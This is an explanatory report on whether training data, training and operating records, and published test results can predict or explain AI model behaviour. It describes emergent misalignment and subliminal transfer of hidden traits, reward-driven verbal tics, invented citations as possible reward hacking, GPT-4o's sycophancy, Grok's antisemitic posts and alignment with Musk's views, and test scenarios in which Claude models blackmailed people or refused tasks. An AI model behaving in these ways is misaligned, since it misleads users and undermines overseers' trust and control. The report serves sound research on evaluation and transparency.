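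The size of the effect also depends on the test. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate also changes with the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. Even a correct forecast of a single rate would therefore be of limited use.

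### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Emergent misalignment is more predictable for someone who has the starting model's weights as well as the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made their predictions from measurements taken before fine-tuning:

1. They ran the starting model on the fine-tuning prompts, recorded the numbers in its middle layers and averaged them.
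2. They did the same for 822 real prompts from chatbot users, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way.
3. They measured how far the numbers for each of these prompts were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts.
4. They fine-tuned the model and scored its answers to the 822 prompts for harmfulness.

The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Li and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) through 0 (the rankings are unrelated) to 1 (they match exactly). It averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

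That is a strong result, but it slightly overstates how accurate the method is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Distance also only ranks the prompts. It can indicate that a model will go wrong on requests for advice sooner than on requests for translations, but not whether the model will become misaligned at all, which is what surprised people about GPT-4o.

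Other experiments by the same researchers show how easily the data could mislead a reader. The researchers rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. For example, an answer that wrongly told someone they couldn't give blood after starting an exercise routine became a function that returned the same answer. Models trained on the code versions showed about half as much misalignment as those trained on the advice versions, even though a summary might describe the two datasets in the same words.

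### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who studied the insecure code closely could at least see that something was wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data contains no visible trace of what the model learns from it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

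The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same or nearly the same weights. To see why, suppose both start as a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1.0. The model answers a question about numbers with *a* + *b*, and *b* alone sets its preference for owls. The teacher's owl training raises its *b* to 1.2, so its answer becomes 2.2. The student is then trained only to copy that answer. Raising either weight reduces the student's error equally, so training raises both by the same amount, which also increases its preference for owls.

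| | *a* | *b* (liking for owls) | Number answer (*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Teacher after owl training | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Student after copying the number | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| A different model | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| The different model after copying the number | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The student's preference for owls increases, although nobody trained it on anything about owls. When a model that started from different weights learns the same number from the same data, its preference for owls decreases.

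*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a general result of this kind, proved by Cloud and colleagues. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem does not establish how far they move, or that any particular trait will become noticeable. Evidence that traits pass between different models is mixed. One study found that they do, but its data still contained hints of the trait.

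Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could also pick up a trait from ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded paraphrases that were unfaithful to the original, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, this copy chose it 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no preference. The increase was 11 points for eagles and only two or three for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance.

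Students could pick up the trait even from sentences that contradicted it. A teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. When a teacher without the preference paraphrased the same insults, its student's preference did not change significantly. Slight differences in tone might have survived the filters, since no human checked the paraphrases systematically. However, the second judging model flagged softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of them, which seems too few to explain so large an effect.

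Reading this data would mislead someone trying to predict which animals the model likes, since a sensible reader would expect it to dislike dolphins. Knowing where the data came from would help more. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model directly. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra names three earlier models as sources of synthetic data, so an outsider would know which models to test, though not which traits to look for.

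### Searching for the hidden signal

Data attribution might suit this problem because it uses gradients to estimate each example's effect on the model, whatever the text is about. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three attribution methods on number sequences from animal-loving teachers. They used three open models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, and three animals per model.

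The best method, EK-FAC, sometimes worked well. In one of the models, training on the highest-scoring 30% of sequences produced as strong a liking for dogs as training on the whole dataset, and training on low-scoring sequences had little or no effect. EK-FAC separated the two groups much less clearly in the same model when the trait was a liking for elephants. On the largest model, no method could identify the responsible sequences for any animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences, so a developer could not know in advance whether the filter would work.

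One reason may be that the signal is spread thinly. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced subliminal learning to "divergence tokens", the few points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. These made up about 10% of the tokens here, scattered over many sequences, so a score for a whole sequence mixes them with tokens that have no effect. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable. Ignoring the divergence tokens in training generally worked better still, but finding them requires comparison with other teachers that have different preferences.

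A more basic limitation of all these methods is that someone has to name the trait first. For example, people would only use attribution scores to find which training examples made a model like dogs if they already suspected the model liked them.

Egan and colleagues got round this by examining changes in the weights instead of the data. They had one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks and fine-tuned a separate copy of the starting model on each dataset. The copies learned different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait changed their weights in much the same way every time. The researchers then found the most consistent change and exaggerated it. The altered model mentioned the animal in conversations about other things, which revealed the trait. The calculation always produces some consistent change, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to examine the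 result. The method also works only for someone who can train models on the data.

### Twenty-four traits

Researchers noticed emergent misalignment and subliminal learning because they were strange. To test how predictable side effects are in general, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 model traits one at a time and measured what happened to the other 23. The traits included cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and a tendency to claim to be sentient. The researchers call a change in a trait they were not trying to alter "spillover".

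They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before post-training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had four ways of strengthening a trait, though not every model could take all four:

- **System prompt:** telling the model to show the trait.
- **Examples in the prompt:** showing it eight answers that express the trait.
- **Fine-tuning:** training it on 50 such answers.
- **Reinforcement learning:** rewarding answers in which a judging model found more of the trait.

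The average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect, and some side effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning the models to be more cooperative made them more likely to help with harmful requests and to punish people. Training them in virtue ethics made them more spiteful. Developers also see odd side effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

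Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompts asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 at best |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
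| The same pair of traits in reverse (how training B changed A) | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a description of the experiment and could look up the trait definitions, but could not see the results. It made forecasts under several theories of how models generalise, but none were clearly better than those it made using its own judgement. The models did no better at forecasting changes in themselves, predicting the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude.

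Running the experiment, even on another model, therefore worked much better than reasoning from its description. Judging by the squared correlations, fine-tuning other models accounted for roughly half of the variation in rank, and Claude's best forecasts for roughly an eighth. The real advantage may be smaller, because two of the three models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B and probably resemble each other more than models from different companies would. The same judge also scored all the answers, so its biases would appear in every set of results. However, the researchers ran each combination only once, and random variation between runs would have made every method look worse.

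These results suggest that outsiders could use published training data in a different way, by training an open-weight model on a company's 50 fine-tuning examples and measuring what else changed. They wouldn't need access to the company's own model. The system prompt method requires only query access and a guess at which trait the company was trying to strengthen, with no training data or weights, and it still predicted spillover better than Claude did. Neither method would be accurate enough to certify a model as safe, but either could indicate which traits to test first.

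### Many models fit the same data

All these surprises arise because training adjusts a model until it does well on the examples, and a great many different models would do equally well on them. In the owl example, every pair of weights that adds up to 2.2 gives the right number. The data puts no limit on *b*, so the liking for owls depends on where the weights started and how training moved them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and isn't enough to determine which is right. The two small networks that agreed on every on-or-off input but differed at 0.5 are another example.

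Evans made the same point about insecure code. A model that is pleasant in ordinary conversation and one that recommends hitmen have equally low loss on the 6,000 programming answers, so the training data doesn't favour either outcome. Evans would still have expected the model to stay pleasant, because in his experience fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually leaves a model's other abilities intact.

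More data narrows the range of behaviours a model could learn from it. Betley and colleagues report a finding by Wang and colleagues that, when the training data mixes secure and insecure code, emergent misalignment appears only if at least 75% of the data is insecure. Further training on a fairly small number of good examples also greatly reduces the misalignment, even if those examples concern another subject. But no dataset covers everything that people will ask a chatbot, so something other than the examples has to determine some of its answers.

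Training examples can have different effects depending on the starting model and the training method. The same insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly misaligned but had no detectable effect on seven other models. When Hunter and colleagues strengthened the same traits by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, the two patterns of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42, lower than that between different models trained the same way. A company that publishes its examples without saying how it used them therefore leaves out information that affects how the model behaves.

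The random seed is the hardest factor to reason about because it has no meaning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned with seed 200 but not with seed 100, on exactly the same data. However, two runs can fall on either side of the significance threshold without differing much, and sampling noise may account for part of the gap between 0.99 and 2.06 points. Two runs per model are also too few to show how much seeds matter in general. Still, the seed also affected how much of the coding task Qwen3-235B could learn before misalignment appeared, which was 97% with one seed and only 75% with the other.

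Seed 200 produced the larger effect in all five models in the table. This may be a coincidence, or the seed may have set something that the runs shared, such as the order of the examples. If the order caused the difference, two developers with identical data, methods and starting weights could end up with models that behave differently because their programs shuffled the examples differently.

A developer could publish the random seed along with everything else. Anyone with the same starting weights, code and equipment could then repeat the run and, if the software behaved identically, get the same model. They would still have to test that model to find out how it behaves, because nobody can tell from the seeds 100 and 200 alone which one leads to the worse outcome.

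## Can records of training and operation explain a behaviour after it appears?

When a model does something nobody foresaw, its developer can search for the cause in training records, such as the data and reward scores, and in operating records, such as which instructions and software were in use that day. Searching for the cause is easier than predicting the behaviour because the developer already knows which behaviour to look for. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of such a search, and most of the decisive evidence was in records that outsiders did not have.

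### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the level did not seem especially alarming at the time.

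The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that it was especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt asking for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses allows a fair comparison:

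| | Share of "goblin" mentions | Share of responses | Mentions ÷ responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 66.7% | 2.5% | 26.7 |
| All other responses | 33.3% | 97.5% | 0.342 |

Mentions of goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. A fashion picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly between the two. The system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but the passages OpenAI has published from it don't mention creatures. Mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so staff suspected the training.

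Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the model's responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others to the same task. Comparing responses to the same task was sensible because some requests, such as for a fantasy story, are likely to produce goblins whatever the reward. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, it tended to score the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

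OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward alone did not explain the goblins in other conversations. Staff tracked goblin mentions through training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. They concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Fine-tuning could then reinforce the behaviour, because developers often reuse a model's own responses as training examples. A rewarded word can enter the next set of examples and become more common still. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

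OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The explanation is convincing because several independent records support it. However, OpenAI does not report the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training with only that reward removed. The spread of the habit would explain the equal rise with and without the prompt, but some other change in training could also have raised both rates. OpenAI also does not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins.

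### Could anyone outside OpenAI have found the cause?

Each step of the investigation needed a different record:

| What OpenAI found | Record it used | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words had become more common | Word counts from ChatGPT before and after a launch | Their own conversations |
| Nerdy produced most of the goblins | ChatGPT responses labelled by personality | Their own tests with Nerdy switched on and off |
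| A reward favoured creature words | Responses and scores from reinforcement learning | No equivalent |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | Responses sampled throughout training, with and without the prompt | Only the finished models |
| Later training data contained the habit | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | No equivalent |

A patient outsider could therefore have discovered the link with Nerdy and might reasonably have blamed its system prompt, but finding the reward required access to OpenAI's training records.

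Outsiders had one clue before OpenAI explained the behaviour. The instructions for Codex were public on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that they banned a list of creatures. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the ban on 28 April, the day before OpenAI's explanation. The model was never to mention the creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Readers could tell from the ban that OpenAI had a problem with its model mentioning goblins, but not whether the cause was books in the pretraining data, a system prompt or a reward.

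The usual published documents would not have supplied the missing step. Model cards and summaries of training data do not include the reward scores for individual responses. Even a full list of reward signals would probably have described this one as encouraging a nerdy personality, because that was what OpenAI intended. The company discovered the preference for goblins only by examining the scores. An outside investigator would have needed the scored responses, or permission to run searches on them.

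### Invented citations in open models

Some developers release a checkpoint from each stage of training, so outsiders can find the stage at which a behaviour appeared. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used such checkpoints to study why language models invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If a reward favours answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, a model could score well by inventing them.

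The study covered three families of open models with 8 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion weights. Each family had four checkpoints: the model after pretraining, after fine-tuning, after training on preferences between answers, and in its final form. Naboulsi gave all 12 checkpoints the same 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi then used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the works cited in the answers existed.

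For the real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation rose from 4.78% after pretraining to 56.66% in the final models. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the figures became 8.10% and 44.76%. The checkpoints in each original family share the same pretraining, so the rise within a family must come from post-training.

Part of the rise comes from the final models citing sources more often. Only 5.3% of the pretrained 13-billion-weight model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final version's, so the pretrained model had far fewer chances to get one wrong. The exact rates are also uncertain because, in a hand check of 150 citations, only about 78% of those the automatic process had labelled as invented really were.

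Most of the change had happened by the end of fine-tuning. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. This counts against a simple version of the reward-hacking explanation, because fine-tuning usually involves no reward signal. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the fine-tuning examples came from models that developers had already trained with rewards.

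Naboulsi also tested whether a careless reward could encourage models to invent citations. A simple scoring program, trained only on surface features of citations, scored the final model's answers above the pretrained model's about 86% of the time. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mainly rewarding the number of citations. The test shows that a reward could favour invented citations, but it doesn't show whether the rewards used for these models did so.

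Instruction-following is another possible explanation. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. A model trained to follow instructions may supply two references whether or not it can produce real ones. To distinguish this from reward hacking, researchers would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results, which the study did not do.

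The public checkpoints therefore let an outsider trace the behaviour only to the training stage. OpenAI could trace its goblins further because it had the score for each response. Outsiders with enough computing power could run the missing experiment on a fully open model such as Olmo.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI's records were less conclusive when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

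OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

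The weight given to each reward can determine which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose the main reward prefers an honest answer, while users' ratings favour a flattering one:

| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Combined, with ratings weighted 30% | Combined, with ratings weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

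With these invented numbers, training favours honesty when the weight is 30% and flattery when it is 40%. A published list of the rewards would be the same in both cases. To predict the change, an outsider would need to know each reward's weight and have some idea of how it scores typical answers.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It does not report retraining the model without the new reward, so the thumbs-up data is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

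The test records explain why OpenAI released the update. Results from its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Outsiders had even less information. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes.

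### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

A behaviour can also change when nobody has touched the model's training. In August 2025, users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the models:

- **Requests went to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
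- **A faulty setting corrupted the output.** From 25 August, some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the answer. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- **The most probable token sometimes disappeared.** To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens before choosing one. A bug in another program, which translates code for Google's AI chips, made this method return completely wrong results in some circumstances.

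The last bug shows how hard such a fault can be to find. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this one. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which calculations ran just before, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

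No one could have explained these faults from Claude's training record, even with all of it. The useful evidence came from the history of software changes, data on where requests went, and small test programs that reproduced the faults. Anthropic's usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had limited access to the conversations that had gone wrong, because the company's privacy rules restrict when staff can read them. Fuller records of operation would have made the diagnosis easier but somewhat reduced users' privacy.

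Users' experiences seemed to contradict one another because some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025), and it published the full explanation five days later.

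### The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update the night before had added old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

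xAI already published Grok's system prompts, so this should have been an easy case for outsiders. Yet the sentence about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. Before xAI gave its account, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had drawn attention to a different line in the public prompt, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That was a reasonable explanation from the evidence available. The line may well have contributed, but according to xAI the main culprits were instructions that the public could not see.

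Wccftech quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in that the company had not changed the weights. But an instruction's effect depends on the model that receives it, and another model might not have praised Hitler when given the same three passages. The record of instructions explains why Grok's behaviour changed that night, but not why those words had such an extreme effect, which depends on the weights.

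Published prompts were more useful for explaining a slower change in Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the *Times* asked Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. It did this through xAI's API, which lets programs query a model directly. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it said that the data pointed to the left. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions.

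This is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift, because the reporters could change the prompt and see the answers change. But the evidence depends on the published prompts being complete, and the MechaHitler episode gives some reason to doubt that.

Prompts do not always contain an obvious cause of a behaviour. That same month, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought about a controversial subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the model took such questions as a cue to align its answer with Musk or xAI. The company responded by adding an instruction that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

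### One model name, several products

In the Grok experiment, the version that xAI sold to businesses without its editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers than the chatbot on X, though people called both Grok. Products that share a model's name can therefore behave differently, and an explanation that holds for one may not hold for another.

System prompts are one source of these differences. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, but that updates to them did not apply to its API. The published prompts left out descriptions of the tools Claude could use. xAI regularly released the prompts for Grok, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their most advanced systems.

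A prompt can also give a model facts that were not in its training data. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude system prompt that describes how Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. These events took place after the training data ended, and according to the prompt, Claude knows about them only from this notice. The same model, used through the API without the notice or a web search, could not answer questions about the suspension reliably. The end date of the training data normally supports firm predictions about what a model cannot know, but it is a weaker guide when a product adds newer facts.

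Developers can also update a model frequently under the same name. By the time of the sycophantic update, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. Such a change can happen partway through a study. States United was testing how Google's AI answers handled questions from voters for *AI and Elections* when, in about February 2026, many of the written summaries turned into lists of links. The change seemed more pronounced for election questions than for other subjects. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, it mentioned both accuracy and making money from search. That answer is weak evidence, because a model has no reliable information about its developer's decisions unless someone supplies it.

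### Who gave voters the wrong deadline?

The difference between a model and a product came into dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy, commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions voters ask. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The testers judged that errors in 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

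The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. When one user asked Claude when the election in Michigan's 4th congressional district was and how to vote, it gave deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones.

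Anthropic replied that the testers had used its API for part of the research, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible, because a company can add election information or extra instructions to its own app, and people who query the model through the API may not get them. The testers answered that they had compared Claude's responses through the API with those on the website and found them similar. If so, the missing safeguards cannot explain much of the error rate.

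The testers' comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it was an internal study and NPR gives no figures from it. Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive, and the report does not say which ones or what difference they would have made.

In early 2024, a group of election officials and AI researchers tested five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) noted that testing through APIs did not exactly represent how people use chatbots on their phones and computers. Anthropic said it did not train its model often enough to keep up with particular elections, so it would soon introduce a measure to give users accurate voting information.

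A log of the run behind each answer could resolve the dispute if it also listed the active safeguards. Researchers could then repeat the Michigan question in the app and through the API, adding one missing safeguard at a time until the wrong deadlines stopped. If Claude still gave wrong deadlines with every safeguard in place, the cause would have to be the pages it retrieved or the model itself.

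## Do published test results and behaviour rules predict what a model will do in use?

When testers asked Claude voting questions in October 2026, about one answer in three was wrong or out of date. Voters who asked the same version of Claude similar questions that month would probably have seen a similar error rate, but the result doesn't help predict Claude's answers about tax or medicine. The test results in system cards have the same limitation, because they support predictions only about inputs like those the developer tested. Rules for model behaviour cover much more ground, but they describe what the developer wants, and the model may do something else.

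### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from last month and finds that its model failed in 50. The failure rate for the whole month is then probably close to 0.5%. If it finds no failures, the rate may still be above zero, because a sample can easily miss a rare failure. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how common the failure could still be.

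Call the true failure rate p. The model passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

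p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could still fail in up to 3,000 of them.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
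| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true figures may be far lower than these limits. But to show that its chatbot fails no more than once a day, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many conversations as its customers have in three days.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 10,000 prompts, but a model that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle the others. The 10,000 prompts may then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit near 3%.

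Refusals reduce the evidence as well. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so the refused tasks don't count as evidence. If a model refused half of 1,000 tasks, only 500 would count, and the limit would double from 0.3% to 0.6%.

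### Real use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will meet. Tests run before release cannot be such a sample, because nobody has used the model yet. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but 1% of real conversations are of a kind that the tests left out, and the model fails in a tenth of those. It would then fail in 0.1% of all conversations, or 10,000 a day if it has 10 million conversations a day. That is more than three times the 0.03% limit given by the rule, even if the developer made no mistake in its testing.

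Reviews done before a model is put into use are likely to miss some behaviour that appears in long tasks, because a one-day review can include few tasks that take many hours. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its staff use it widely as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring that internal use.

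Testing for misbehaviour is also a significantly harder scientific problem than testing for ability, according to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. To show that a model can solve a problem, a tester only needs to see it succeed, but a test for misbehaviour must establish whether the model actually will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

Some tests overstate how often a model will misbehave because they are designed to find the worst it can do. In the experiments in which Claude models blackmailed an engineer or executive, the researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives. Aengus Lynch, who led one of Anthropic's studies, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model planned to email the chief executive, the team would add that the chief executive was on a plane. The blackmail rate in such a test therefore poorly predicts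 how often the model will blackmail anyone in an office.

The same article quotes a July 2025 AISI report that criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme scenarios help identify real dangers. Both can be right, since a test can show that a behaviour is possible without measuring how common it is.

### Tests that were in the training data

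If a model has memorised the answers to 100 of a test's 500 questions and can solve 60% of the rest, it will score 68% but solve only 60% of new questions.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for this effect in a popular coding test, which uses real bug reports from public software projects. The researchers gave models only the text of a report and asked which file contained the bug. The best model named the right file up to 76% of the time. On projects outside the test, the figure was at most 53%. The difference suggests that the models remembered material from the test, though they may simply have been more familiar with its well-known projects.

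Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between its models' training data and the test questions, so outsiders usually cannot measure it. They can check for it themselves when a model is fully open. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, chose an Olmo model for their experiments because its public training data let them verify that it had not trained on their test questions.

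### The results a company chooses to publish

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having people choose the better of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold scores they didn't like.

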